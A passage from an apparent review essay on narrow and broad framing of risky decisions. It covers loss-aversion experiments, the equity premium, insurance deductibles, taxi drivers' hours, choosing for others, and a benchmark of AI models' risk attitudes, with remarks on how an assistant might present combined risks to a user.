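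Webb and Shu conclude that broad framing improves choices of every kind they tested. They define improvement as a higher average payoff, which is how a risk-neutral person would judge the choices. This hardly matters for small gambles, but in the higher-stakes versions, someone who preferred a sure $30 to a gamble averaging $60 may have been cautious, not mistaken. Their evidence that people understood the gambles better is stronger than their evidence that people chose better.

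Leaving outcomes off the charts could also affect people's choices. Like Benartzi and Thaler, Webb and Shu usually left out any total with less than a 1 percent chance. When they included the unlikely totals for one favorable gamble, 65 percent of people accepted it, compared with 77 percent for the shortened version. An assistant that simplifies its chart by leaving out rare losses may therefore lead someone to accept a risk they would reject if they saw the full chart.

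### Reducing how often people see results

In *The Effect of Myopia and Loss Aversion on Risk Taking* (1997), Thaler, Tversky and colleagues had people divide 100 shares between two funds, one resembling bonds and the other stocks. Participants learned about the funds only by seeing results after each decision. Some made 200 decisions, each covering one simulated month. Others made 25 decisions covering eight months each, or 5 covering forty months each. The people who saw results most often took the least risk and earned the least money. When the experimenters raised all the returns enough to eliminate losses, people took more risk, which supports loss aversion as the cause.

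Many later experiments use a simpler design by Uri Gneezy and Jan Potters (1997), which researchers have also repeated with an AI model. In each of nine rounds, people receive some money and choose how much of it to bet. They have a one-third chance of winning 250 percent of the stake and a two-thirds chance of losing it. One group decides and sees the result every round, and the other decides and sees results for three rounds at a time. In experiments of this type, people with infrequent feedback have generally bet 30 to 80 percent more.

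Evaluating three rounds together makes betting worthwhile for some people who would reject a single round. A $100 bet has a 67 percent chance of losing money in one round, but betting $100 in each of three rounds has a 30 percent chance of an overall loss. Under simple loss aversion, a person should bet on a single round if her loss-aversion coefficient, λ, is below 1.25, and on three rounds together if it is below about 1.56. Someone with a λ of 2.25 should bet nothing in either case.

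Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger (2024), in *The Consequences of Narrow Framing for Risk-Taking*, also allow for diminishing sensitivity and distorted probabilities. With a λ of 1.6, their model rejects one round and accepts three, but with 2.25 it rejects both. The experiment therefore supports the general idea of myopic loss aversion better than it supports any particular value of λ. (People also bet part of their money, whereas simple loss aversion predicts all or nothing.)

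Michael Haigh and John List (2005) ran the experiment with professional traders from the Chicago Board of Trade and found a stronger effect than among students. Experience with risk evidently does not teach people to add up results they see separately, at least in an unfamiliar betting task.

Schwaiger and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Schwaiger and Hueber that reproduced the original result only among the more attentive workers on an online platform. The effect disappeared when the chance of winning rose to 50 percent. This is weaker evidence against the original result than it seems, because at even odds anyone with a loss aversion λ below 2.5 should accept a single round anyway, so evaluating three rounds together has less room to help.

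Beshears and colleagues (2017) posed a more serious challenge to the earlier results, in a study that paid participants over $200,000 in total. They replaced the all-or-nothing bet with a more realistic investment that gained 25 percent or lost 10 percent, and they let returns compound. They found no sign of myopic loss aversion and concluded that the earlier results depended on the artificial bet.

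Schwaiger and colleagues responded with large preregistered experiments on students in the Netherlands and Austria. They changed one feature at a time, including the size of the returns, compounding and the length of the investment. People invested more with infrequent feedback in every condition, and the result held across more than 10,000 ways of analyzing the data. Schwaiger and colleagues suggest that earlier studies were too small to detect a weaker effect. Under simple loss aversion, cutting both returns to a tenth also cuts the advantage of three-round evaluation to a tenth, so the effect should be weaker.

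The newer study better isolates which features matter, because Beshears and colleagues changed several at once in the older one. The newer study also makes it unlikely that the effect is due to just one unusual bet. But a student's allocation in an online task is still very different from a decision about a pension.

In the experiments by Gneezy and Potters and by Thaler and colleagues, the people who saw fewer results also made fewer decisions and could not change their choices between decisions. The experiments therefore don't show the effect of less frequent reports alone. An assistant that sends a yearly summary but still asks about every purchase would change only the reports, and its user might stay as cautious as before.

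Hadar and colleagues kept the feedback and the number of choices constant. In one study, 120 students chose daily between two imaginary coffee shops for 30 days and learned the price after each choice. After day 20, some received ten coupons, each good for one purchase at either shop. Others received a single coupon for the next ten purchases at whichever shop they picked in advance. Those with the single coupon were more likely to choose the shop that was cheaper on average. Three further studies had similar results.

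People can therefore take a longer view even while results keep arriving one by one. But besides changing their perspective, the coupon meant that they lost a discount on any day they went to the other shop. The experiment was also about which shop was cheaper and involved no gamble with possible losses. The result is encouraging for a traveler who will hear about each cancelled trip, but it does not show that she would stop minding the cancellations.

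Whether a loss is final may matter too. Ellis and Freeman cite Alex Imas's (2016) finding that people bracket more broadly when earlier losses are only on paper and more narrowly once they have paid them. If this carries over to an assistant's decisions, a user might react differently to a running balance settled once a year than to a separate charge for every cancelled ticket.

### Favorable gambles that look worse together

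Thomas Langer and Martin Weber (2001) found that people are less likely to accept some good bets when the bets are combined. They drew on other parts of prospect theory besides loss aversion, including diminishing sensitivity.

Consider a loan of $150 that earns $10 in interest 95 percent of the time and is never repaid the other 5 percent. It gains $2 on average. Suppose a person's diminishing sensitivity is so strong that her feeling about an amount grows with its square root, and that she weighs losses 2.25 times as much as gains. One loan is worth

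0.95 × √10 − 0.05 × 2.25 × √150 ≈ +1.6

and she makes it. The table shows what happens when she judges several independent loans by their total.

| Loans | Average total | Chance of an overall loss | Value of the total to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | 5% | +1.6 |
| 10 | $20 | 40% | −2.5 |
| 100 | $200 | 23% | +4.9 |

She accepts one loan but refuses ten, because there is a good chance that at least one of the ten will default, and a single default outweighs the interest on the other nine. If she judged the ten loans separately, they would be worth about +16 to her. She accepts a hundred loans because the interest usually covers the defaults.

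This example works only with strong diminishing sensitivity. If a second dollar lost feels as bad as the first, and the same holds for gains, adding outcomes together never makes a bundle look worse than the sum of its parts. With the much milder curvature that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, she would refuse even the single loan. But people who judge risk by the chance of ending up behind, as the business students tended to, could react the same way without any special curvature.

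Like the loan, non-refundable tickets and declined warranties bring frequent small gains and rare larger losses. The effect is milder for the traveler's tickets because their margin is better. A single non-refundable ticket has a 10 percent chance of costing her more than a refundable one, and a year of twenty has about a 13 percent chance. If the assistant told her only that chance, the yearly plan would sound slightly worse than a single ticket, although it saves her $400 on average.

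### What accepting a displayed total reveals

If the assistant shows the traveler the combined chances for twenty cheap tickets and she accepts, the experiments give some reason to treat that answer as better informed than her earlier refusals. People who see only a description often misjudge the combined chances, and the display corrects the error. Tversky and Kahneman expected practical decisions to be too complex for people to combine "without computational aids," and an assistant could be such an aid.

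The case for broad bracketing is clearest when one set of choices dominates another. Probably none of the 73 percent who chose A and D would defend that choice after seeing that B and C paid $10 more at the same odds. For most repeated bets, though, neither option dominates. The traveler who refuses the cheap tickets gives up money on average but avoids a one-in-eight chance of a worse year, which can be reasonable.

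People can also choose badly when they are shown combined totals. One of Rabin and Weizsäcker's survey questions offered a choice between an even chance of losing $1,000 or breaking even and an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $100. The second option is plainly better, yet 29 percent of people who saw the combined totals chose the first. Rabin and Weizsäcker had no good explanation for this. An assistant should not assume that its user understood a chart just because she responded to it.

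Even a well-understood chart shows only the final total, not the order of the results or how it will feel to receive them. Hadar and colleagues cite an experiment by Ralph Hertwig and others in which people chose between a 10 percent chance of $32 and a sure $3. When people read the odds, 48 percent took the gamble, but only 20 percent did when they learned the odds by sampling. A traveler who approves of a plan when she sees it on a chart may judge it differently after six months of trips, even if her luck has been average.

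In Webb and Shu's first study, the same participants saw both formats, and many gave opposite answers to equivalent gambles. But Webb and Shu did not ask them which of their conflicting answers they would keep. An assistant could show the traveler her refusals alongside her acceptance of the yearly plan, include the rare bad years and the number of cancellations she should expect, and ask which she wants it to follow. Her reply would be much better evidence of her considered wishes than acceptance of a chart alone, and asking again after the first few cancellations would show whether her preference lasts.

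## Evidence from investors, insurance buyers and firms

Decisions about savings, insurance and work let researchers test bracketing with more money at stake than in laboratory experiments, often over many years, but with less control. Researchers can tell people the odds in an experiment, but they don't know what odds a homeowner has in mind when she picks an insurance policy, or what other risks she is weighing. Her caution therefore has more possible explanations than the same caution in a laboratory.

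### Why stocks have paid so much more than bonds

According to Benartzi and Thaler, American stocks returned about 7 percent a year after inflation from 1926 to about 1990, while treasury bills returned less than 1 percent. Economists call this gap the equity premium. Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott argued in 1985 that ordinary caution could explain it only if investors had a coefficient of relative risk aversion above 30, when earlier estimates were close to 1. Someone with a coefficient of 30 who faced an even chance of living on $100,000 or $50,000 would accept a guaranteed $51,209 instead.

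Benartzi and Thaler's own explanation is myopic loss aversion. In one of their examples, stocks gain 8 percent a year on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percent, and a safe asset pays a sure 1 percent. The table shows what $100 in each is worth to an investor with λ = 2.25 who adds up her gains and losses over periods of different lengths. (It assumes that returns follow a bell curve and ignores compounding.)

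| Evaluation period | Average gain on stocks | Chance of a loss | Value of stocks | Value of safe asset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $0.67 | 45% | −1.8 | +0.1 |
| 6 months | $4 | 39% | −0.8 | +0.5 |
| 1 year | $8 | 34% | +2.2 | +1 |
| 5 years | $40 | 19% | +34 | +5 |

The investments are the same in every row. The average gain grows in proportion to time, but the spread grows only with the square root of time, so losses matter less over longer periods. An investor finds the two assets equally attractive if she evaluates them about every nine months.

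Benartzi and Thaler did this with real returns, in a paper they circulated in 1993 and published in 1995. For each evaluation period from 1 to 18 months, they drew 10,000 returns at random from the record for 1926 to 1990 and ranked them from best to worst. They then valued the results with full prospect theory, including diminishing sensitivity and distorted probabilities. In the 1993 version, stocks became as attractive as bonds or bills when the evaluation period was between 9 and 12 months. The comparison they trusted most, between stocks and five-year bonds with returns not adjusted for inflation, gave a period of 11 to 12 months.

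They found a year plausible because people file taxes and receive their most complete statements annually. They also calculated that a mix of about half stocks and half bonds would suit an investor who evaluates their portfolio once a year. This was the most common split in TIAA-CREF, a large pension plan for American university staff.

They then calculated how large the premium would need to be if investors evaluated their portfolios less often. With annual evaluation it is 6.5 percent a year, the actual figure in their data. It falls to 4.65 percent with two-year evaluation, 3 percent with five-year and 1.4 percent with twenty-year. They called the 5.1-point difference between annual and twenty-year evaluation "the price of excessive vigilance." An assistant that managed a person's savings could hold the stocks for her, but she could still check their value often.

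### What the calculation leaves open

Benartzi and Thaler solved for the evaluation period that would make their theory fit the premium, then judged whether it was reasonable. They did not observe how often anyone evaluated a portfolio. The period they inferred depends on λ. When they kept loss aversion but removed the other parts of prospect theory, a λ of 2.25 gave eight months, and a twelve-month period required a λ of 2.77. In the simplified example above, lowering λ to 1.955, the average in the meta-analysis by Brown and colleagues, shortens the period from nine months to about six.

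The premium of stocks over bonds has also grown over time, which the theory does not easily explain. Benartzi and Thaler cite Jeremy Siegel's finding that stocks returned 5.7 percent a year after inflation between 1802 and 1870, not much less than the 6.4 percent they returned between 1926 and 1990. Over the same two periods, the return on short-term government bonds fell from 5.1 percent to 0.5 percent. If people have always disliked losses and checked their holdings about once a year, it is hard to see why early investors accepted a premium of only 0.6 points. Investors may never have expected the returns they got, in which case the historical gap is a poor measure of the premium they demanded.

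Other economists have tried to explain the premium without narrow bracketing. Thomas Rietz suggested in 1988 that investors fear a rare economic catastrophe. Benartzi and Thaler object that the data already include the crash of 1929, and that the catastrophe would have to ruin stocks but not bonds. George Constantinides proposed that people hate to consume less than they are used to. Benartzi and Thaler reply that pension funds, endowments and very rich people own most stocks, and that they need not consume less when the market falls. Gregory Mankiw and Stephen Zeldes found that people who own stocks have different spending patterns from people who don't, and that this explains part of the premium.

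Barberis and Huang (2006), in *The Loss Aversion / Narrow Framing Approach to the Equity Premium Puzzle*, extend the behavioral explanation by combining loss aversion with narrow framing, because an investor who considered her stocks together with her other risks would mind their ups and downs less. Their account and Benartzi and Thaler's show that narrow bracketing could produce an equity premium as large as the observed one. Researchers have to change what investors see to find out whether narrow bracketing affects their choices.

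### Experiments on what investors see

Larson, List and Metcalfe (2016), in *Can Myopic Loss Aversion Explain the Equity Premium Puzzle?*, studied professional currency traders who had signed up to try a new trading platform and did not know they were in an experiment. Each trader received an imaginary £1 million and had two weeks to trade a fund that tracked the dollar, earning £1 of credit on a related platform for every £500 of profit. The experiment varied only how often traders saw the fund's price, which was every second for some and every four hours for others. Everyone could trade at any time.

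Over the last two days, the traders who saw prices every four hours kept 36.4 percent of their portfolios in the fund, compared with 27.4 percent for those who saw every change. They also made 53 percent more profit. Years of trading experience made little difference to the effect.

The extra profit is weak evidence that seeing fewer prices improved the traders' judgment. Larson and colleagues designed the fund to rise by counting upward movements in the exchange rate slightly more than downward ones. It returned 236 percent on average, largely because of one exceptional week, so almost anyone who held more of it earned more. The traders weren't risking their own money. In both groups, the average profit was higher than the 90th-percentile profit, so a few traders made much of the money.

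Dropout is another problem. Of the 342 people who registered, 35 percent never logged in, and the analysis covers only 151 professionals who made at least one trade. If seeing prices every second discouraged some people from trading at all, the people left in each group may have differed from the start.

The difference in investment emerged only in the last three days. Larson and colleagues attribute the delay to learning, since nobody had told the traders what return to expect. But the two groups may also have learned different things. One group saw about 1,555 prices on average and the other about 14, and a trend is easier to miss among hundreds of small movements. Some of the effect could therefore come from different beliefs about the fund rather than different feelings about losses.

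A rule change in Israel provided a test on a whole population of savers. Until late 2009, the government's website for comparing retirement funds showed each fund's return over the past month. The regulator then banned showing returns for any period shorter than twelve months, both on the site and in the funds' marketing. Savers could still work out the latest month's return from the 12-month and 13-month figures, so the rule made monthly returns harder to see without removing the information.

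In *The Display of Information and Household Investment Behavior*, Shaton (2017) compared about 350 retirement funds with nearly 1,200 mutual funds that the rule did not cover. Relative to the mutual funds, trading in retirement funds fell by 30 or 38 percent (Shaton gives both figures). Savers also moved money toward riskier retirement funds. For each standard deviation of extra volatility, a fund's monthly inflows rose by about 20 percent and its outflows fell by about 10 percent.

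This pattern fits myopic loss aversion, because returns over twelve months are smoother and make losses less prominent. But the flow of money into and out of funds also stopped responding to past returns, whether over one month or twelve. Shaton concludes that savers were paying less attention overall. The rule lengthened the period each figure covered, but the website still reported new figures every month.

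Another Israeli reform complicates the comparison. In 2010, the securities regulator required some mutual funds that could hold large amounts of high-yield corporate bonds to add an exclamation mark to their names. *The Exclamation Mark of Cain* found that these funds then attracted much less money. If investors left risky mutual funds because of the warning, risky retirement funds would look more popular by comparison. However, Shaton found a similar increase in inflows when measuring risk by the share of a fund in equities. A warning about bonds should have affected that result less, so the exclamation marks probably don't explain the whole increase.

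Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *Does Aggregated Returns Disclosure Increase Portfolio Risk Taking?*, found no effect of less frequent feedback on risk taking in a year-long experiment. In the summer of 2008, they gave 597 American adults $325 each to divide among four real mutual funds, and a year later they paid out what the investments were worth. They paid half of the participants to look at their returns every week and the other half every six months.

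On average, people put about 66 percent of the money into stocks, and the two groups differed by only 0.03 percentage points. The results rule out, with 95 percent confidence, an increase of more than 3.6 points from less frequent viewing. Thaler and colleagues had found an increase of 28.7 points in the laboratory when people saw yearly returns instead of monthly ones. No effect appeared later in the year or among the 47 percent of participants who had refused an even chance of winning $8 or losing $5.

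Beshears and colleagues also found that showing people the return on their whole portfolio instead of on each fund did not make them invest more in stocks. Graphs of past returns raised investment in stocks by 9 to 11 points, but graphs of five-year returns worked no better than graphs of one-year returns. Compared with the one-year graphs, the five-year graphs raised holdings of American stocks by 4.2 points and lowered holdings of international stocks by 6.2 points. The best years for international stocks looked spectacular on the one-year graph and much less so on the five-year one.

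People in the six-monthly group still logged in about 18 times during the year, mostly without a reminder, and could see what their funds were worth. Those in the weekly group logged in about 61 times. According to the table above, a loss-averse investor should avoid stocks whether she evaluates her portfolio every week or every three weeks, so the experiment is a weak test of Benartzi and Thaler's theory. It is a better test of the suggestion that a bank or an assistant should send fewer reports, because real clients can log in too.

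### Why the results disagree

The three studies changed different things. The traders could learn about an unfamiliar fund only from the prices on the platform. The monthly figure was removed from almost every place where Israeli savers might have seen it. The Americans were choosing among familiar kinds of funds, and many kept looking regardless of how often the researchers asked them to look.

The time between results may matter as well. The laboratory follow-up by Beshears and colleagues included a version of Gneezy and Potters's all-or-nothing bet with a week between results. People who learned each result as it came bet about as much as people who learned only the total after three weeks. Each version of the experiment had only 80 people, so it could have missed a moderate effect. But the results of an assistant's decisions also arrive over weeks and months, so the assistant should not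 count on less frequent reports to make its user bolder. Whether reporting her losses less often would be fair to her is a separate question.

None of these studies shows that people became better off. How much money people gain by taking more risk depends heavily on the period studied. Holding more of the traders' fund was profitable because the fund more than tripled in value, but the Americans invested just before the 2008 crash, in which a riskier portfolio would have lost more. Shaton estimates that the shift toward riskier funds could raise an average household's retirement wealth by 10 to 20 percent, but does not claim that savers had been choosing badly before the rule.

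### The price of a low deductible

Home insurance shows more clearly how much people pay to avoid small risks. The deductible is the part of a claim that the customer pays, and a lower deductible means a higher premium. Sydnor (2010), in *(Over)insuring Modest Risks*, examined the choices of 50,000 homeowners and found that 83 percent had a deductible below the highest available, although the extra cover cost much more than it was worth on average. Ordinary risk aversion could explain these choices only at implausibly high levels, as Rabin's calibration theorem would suggest.

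Suppose a homeowner can lower her deductible from $1,000 to $500 for $100 a year, and has a 4 percent chance of making a claim in any year. These figures are close to the averages in Sydnor's data. The lower deductible saves her an average of $20 a year on claims, which is $80 less than it costs. Over twenty years, keeping the higher deductible would save her $1,600 on average. She would end up worse off only if she made five or more claims, and the chance of that is about one in a thousand if claims are independent.

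An assistant that renewed her policy every year could easily take over this decision. But narrow bracketing with a λ of 2.25 does not explain why she chose the low deductible. With that policy as her reference point, the higher deductible gains $100 in a year without a claim and loses $400 in a year with one. A single year of it is worth

0.96 × 100 − 2.25 × 0.04 × 400 = +60

so she should prefer it even if she ignores all the other years. She would need a λ above 6 to refuse.

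The choice makes more sense if she sees the premium as an ordinary expense instead of a loss and gives too much weight to unlikely events. Under Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, a 4 percent chance of a loss gets a weight of about 9.7 percent. The possible extra $500 then counts as 0.097 × 2.25 × 500, or about 109, and paying $100 to avoid it seems worthwhile.

She may also be wrong about how often people make claims. The low deductible would pay for itself if she made a claim every five years. A researcher can't use insurance records alone to distinguish someone who believes the chance of a claim is 10 percent from someone who knows it is 4 percent but treats it like 10. An assistant could tell her the actual rate and see whether she changes her mind. If she does, she had the wrong odds, and the assistant has learned little about her attitude to losses.

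*Modeling the 'Pseudodeductible' in Insurance Claims Decisions* adds that homeowners are often reluctant to claim for small losses that their policy covers. They act as though their deductible were higher than it is, so the low deductible they paid for is worth even less. This reluctance could also be one reason they get the odds wrong, because someone who remembers every burst pipe may forget how seldom she filed a claim.

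A shortage of cash is a better reason to pay for insurance. Ericson and Sydnor (2018), in *Liquidity Constraints and the Value of Insurance*, explain that people who are short of cash care about when they have to pay as well as how much. If an extra $500 would put someone into expensive debt, the repair costs them more than the bill. *MA and Overinsurance* (2015) describes a related problem for people who have the money but divide it into mental budgets. If their repair budget is empty, they may leave the damage unrepaired. Insurance then lets them use things that would otherwise stay broken.

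An assistant could address both problems by putting the $100 it saves each year in a separate repair fund. As with the warranties, a homeowner with no savings could keep the low deductible until she had a reserve. The assistant should also check that she has enough coverage for a disaster, since *Coverage Neglect in Homeowners Insurance* documents the opposite mistake of insuring too little against very large losses. The savings from a higher deductible could help pay for more coverage.

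The homeowner's expected saving of $80 a year is easy to establish, but it is harder to tell whether she would be better off. The records don't show how much she would worry about the larger bill, or what she would choose if she saw the total for twenty years.

### Taxi drivers who stop early

People can also bracket their work one day at a time. Suppose a taxi driver goes home as soon as she has earned $200. On a busy day, at $40 an hour, she stops after five hours, and on a slow day, at $20 an hour, she works ten. Over the two days she earns $400 for fifteen hours. For the same fifteen hours, she would earn $450 if she worked seven and a half each day, and $500 if she worked ten on the busy day and five on the slow one.

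Colin Camerer and colleagues (1997) found signs of narrow bracketing in *Labor Supply of New York City Cabdrivers*. Drivers tended to work fewer hours on days when they earned more per hour, and the pattern was strongest among inexperienced drivers. Camerer and colleagues suggested that drivers set a daily income target and experience anything below it as a loss. They estimated that drivers could have earned about 5 percent more by spreading the same total hours evenly across days.

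The economist Henry Farber disputed this in several papers. In *Is Tomorrow Another Day?* (2005), he found that a driver's decision to stop depended mainly on how long she had worked, not on how much she had earned. In *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain* (2015), he analyzed data from every New York taxi trip between 2009 and 2013. Drivers generally worked longer when hourly earnings were higher. New drivers who responded less to earnings were more likely to quit, and those who stayed quickly learned to work more when they could earn more per hour.

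The later data cover far more drivers and days, so they are better evidence about how most drivers behave. Some beginners may still follow daily targets, and an assistant that planned their shifts could save them some wasted hours. The assistant should be slower to assume that experienced drivers are making a mistake when they go home early, since they may just be tired.

### Executives who want fewer risks than their firm

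In *Misbehaving* (2015), Richard Thaler describes asking 23 executives at one company whether they would take on a project with an even chance of gaining $2 million or losing $1 million. This is Samuelson's coin toss with the stakes multiplied by 10,000. Only three said yes. Their chief executive wanted all 23 projects. Together, the projects would gain $11.5 million on average, and if they were independent, the chance of an overall loss would be less than 5 percent.

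The executives may have been making sensible decisions for themselves. An executive might get a modest bonus if her project succeeded but lose her job if it failed. The company would bear the combined result of all 23 projects, but each executive would bear only her own, like the hundred users who each took a single toss. A firm can change this by judging managers on whether a project was a good bet when they chose it, or by giving the decisions to someone responsible for the combined result.

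Benartzi and Thaler describe similar incentives in pension funds. A fund may last as long as the company, but the person who runs it must report results regularly and will probably move on within a few years. Foundations and universities have a further reason for caution, because many are allowed to spend only a fixed percentage of their endowment's average value over the last few years. A long fall in the market therefore forces them to cut programs, and adding up returns over a longer period would not prevent those cuts.

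Surveys suggest that managers' caution extends well beyond one company. *Overcoming a bias against risk* (Tim Koller, Dan Lovallo and Zane Williams, 2012) describes a survey that asked 1,500 executives about a $100 million investment that could return $400 million or lose everything. The investment would break even on average with a 75 percent chance of failure, but most executives would accept only a far lower chance. They were about as cautious when the investment was $10 million, an amount that a large company could risk many times over. The survey asked about hypothetical investments and did not track the results of real ones.

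Pooling projects could also remove a useful safeguard. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argued that managers who consider each project in isolation are too afraid of its risk but also expect it to go better than similar projects have. Their caution partly offsets their optimism, just as a household that judges warranties one at a time has more room for error in its estimates.

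### Automated advice and the habit of checking

Automated investment services already take over some decisions that people tend to make one at a time. Francesco D'Acunto, Nagpurnanand Prabhala and Alberto Rossi (2019), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising*, studied a tool that an Indian brokerage offered its clients. It analyzed all of a client's stocks together and proposed a better combination. Clients who had owned fewer than five stocks became more diversified, and their portfolios became less volatile and performed better. Those who had owned more than ten traded more but did no better on average.

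The tool also reduced some common mistakes, such as the tendency to sell stocks that have risen and keep those that have fallen. This gives some support to broader bracketing across investments, although the main benefit was lower risk rather than greater willingness to take it. The clients had chosen to use the tool, so they may have differed from other investors in ways that affected the results.

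News affects how often people look at their investments. In *Financial Attention*, Nachum Sicherman and colleagues (2016) found that American retirement savers logged in to their accounts 9.5 percent less after the market fell. Avoiding bad news may spare them some distress, but an assistant can't assume that a client who has stopped logging in is content with her losses.

D'Acunto and colleagues found that clients logged in more often after they adopted the automated tool. Someone who hands her investments to an assistant may likewise start watching them more closely. If Benartzi and Thaler are right, she would then find it harder to keep a riskier portfolio.

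## Experiments on people and AI models choosing for someone else

A person who invests someone else's money loses nothing herself when a bet goes wrong, so she might find it easier to look past single losses and judge the total. Researchers have tested this with people for years, and have more recently begun to measure how AI models choose for a user.

### People who choose for others

In *Myopic Investment Management*, Eriksen and Kvaløy (2010) had participants take risks with the money of "clients". The participants behaved as myopic loss aversion predicts, even though the losses were not theirs. They also took less risk with their clients' money than with their own.

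Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016), in *Deciding for Others Reduces Loss Aversion*, found the opposite on the second point. They ran a large experiment, with real payments, on a random sample of the Danish population. People made the same choices for others as for themselves when no option could lose money, but took more risk for others when losses were possible. In the working paper of the same title, Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2013) used a statistical model of the choices and attributed the extra risk to lower loss aversion.

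Lower loss aversion is different from broader bracketing. Suppose a woman's loss-aversion coefficient (λ) is 2.25 for her own money and 1.8 for a stranger's. She would refuse Samuelson's toss for herself but accept it for the stranger, where it is worth +10. A less favorable toss, which wins $150 or loses $100, is worth −15 to her when she chooses for the stranger. Two such tosses are worth +10 if she evaluates them together, but she would refuse both if she judged each one separately.

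The two experiments also differ on whether people become bolder or more cautious when choosing for someone else, and the wider literature doesn't settle the question. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, combined 49 studies with 7,576 participants. The average difference in risk-taking between choosing for oneself and for others was 0.009 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from −0.092 to 0.109. The difference was also close to zero for financial choices that mixed gains with possible losses, where loss aversion should matter most.

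That average combines results that differed by type of decision. People took less risk for others than for themselves in medical decisions (by 0.27 standard deviations) and more in decisions about relationships (by 0.55), such as whether a friend should approach someone they like. In financial choices that involved only losses, where people often gamble to avoid a sure loss, they gambled less for others. In choices that involved only gains, they took slightly more risk for others, though that result was borderline.

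Both financial results are shifts toward risk neutrality. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Decisions for Others Are Less Risk-Averse in the Gain Frame*, found the same two shifts when people chose for a stranger. For a friend, people were as cautious about gains as they were for themselves. *Risk Preferences in Surrogate Decision Making* likewise reports a difference for strangers but not for friends. One explanation is that people feel less strongly about a stranger's outcomes. *Deciding for others as a neutral party recruits risk-neutral perspective-taking* raises the possibility that people go by the average outcome because it is the easiest standard to defend when they know little about what the other person wants. An AI assistant also knows little about what a new user wants.

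Nearly all the financial studies used small sums, so they are weak evidence of how someone would manage a stranger's pension. Incentives also affect how much risk people take. Batteux and colleagues describe an experiment by Pollmann, Potters and Trautmann in which people took more risk for others than for themselves, but the difference disappeared when the experimenters held them accountable. In *Myopic risk-taking in tournaments*, Eriksen and Kvaløy (2012) found that participants competing for a prize took more risk the more often they evaluated their investments, which is the reverse of the usual effect.

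### How clients judge an unlucky agent

An agent who takes good risks for someone else can still be blamed when they turn out badly. *Good decision vs. good results* reports three experiments in which an agent made risky investments for a client, who then evaluated and rewarded the agent. The clients knew exactly what strategy the agent had followed, so they learned nothing more about the quality of the decision from the result. Their evaluations and payments still depended strongly on whether the investment succeeded, even when they had told the agent in advance how much they wanted to invest.

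An assistant that learns from its user's ratings could learn her narrow bracketing this way. Suppose she rates each of Samuelson's tosses when it lands, in proportion to how the result feels to her, and her λ is 2.25. Accepting a toss gets an average rating of −12.5, and refusing it gets zero. Training on those ratings would teach the assistant to refuse, however many tosses lie ahead. If she rated only the total after a hundred tosses, the same training would teach it to accept.

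The last finding suggests that the traveler with the twenty cheap tickets could approve the whole year's plan in January and still rate the assistant poorly in March for a cancelled trip. A designer would have to make sure the training gave her January approval more weight than her March rating.

### How cautious AI models are with single bets

In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) measured the risk attitudes of nine AI models in November 2026. In their basic task, a model chooses between a sure amount of 5 to 15 tokens and a gamble with equal chances of 20 tokens or nothing. The tokens have no value outside the game. The researchers repeat the question many times to find the model's certainty equivalent, the sure amount at which it switches away from the gamble.

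The gamble averages 10 tokens. Because the sure amounts are whole numbers, a model that chooses the gamble over a sure 9 tokens but takes a sure 10 gets a certainty equivalent of about 9.5, which counts as risk-neutral here. A lower certainty equivalent means more caution.

Mikaelson and colleagues ran the task with three beneficiaries: the model itself, a human and another AI. For the last two, they asked the model to estimate what the beneficiary would prefer.

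| Model | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 | 9.46 | 9.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | 9.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

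The first five models chose differently depending on the beneficiary, and all five were most cautious when choosing for a human. Llama went from risk-seeking to roughly risk-neutral when the beneficiary was human. The other four models made no meaningful distinction between beneficiaries. GPT-5.6 gave the same answer for everyone.

How well do these figures match what people want? It depends on the reference point. If a person measures from zero, every outcome is a gain, and simple loss aversion gives her a certainty equivalent of 10. If she treats the sure amount s as already hers, gambling gains 20 − s or loses s, and she switches where

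20 − s = λs, or s = 20/(1 + λ)

She switches at about 6.8 tokens if λ is 1.955, the average in the meta-analysis by Brown and colleagues, and at about 6.2 if λ is 2.25. On that reading, even Kimi's 7.76 underestimates a typical person's caution, since it corresponds to a λ of about 1.6.

Some models became more cautious when each token was worth $10 to the person. Gemini's certainty equivalent fell by another 0.67 tokens, and Sonnet's and DeepSeek's fell by smaller amounts. GPT-5.6's again did not change.

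The size of the bet had a more consistent effect. In a separate experiment in dollars, the gamble paid either half or one and a half times its average, and the average ranged from $10 to $10 million. Four frontier models became more cautious as the stakes rose. To avoid the gamble, Gemini and Opus 5 gave up about 5 percent of the average when it was $10 and about 15 percent when it was $10 million. Sonnet 5's share rose from 10 to 24 percent, and GPT-5.6's from zero to about 8 percent. Two smaller models, Llama and Qwen, stayed close to risk-neutral at every size.

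These figures don't fit a single attitude to total wealth. At the lowest stakes, Sonnet treated about $9 for certain as equal to an even chance of $5 or $15. If it had constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), its r would be about 0.08 per dollar, and it would refuse to risk more than about $8.50 on a coin toss, however large the prize. It would also accept just over $5 million in place of an even chance of $5 million or $15 million, but it actually required about $7.6 million. Its caution grew with the size of the bet, as it would in someone who judges each bet alone. But the questions mentioned no other wealth or risks that Sonnet could have taken into account.

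Mikaelson and colleagues are unsure why the frontier models behave this way. The models may be reproducing a human pattern from their training data, or later training may have made them careful about large consequences. Either way, someone who tries out an assistant with $1,000 can't assume it will treat her retirement savings the same way.

### Calculation and context

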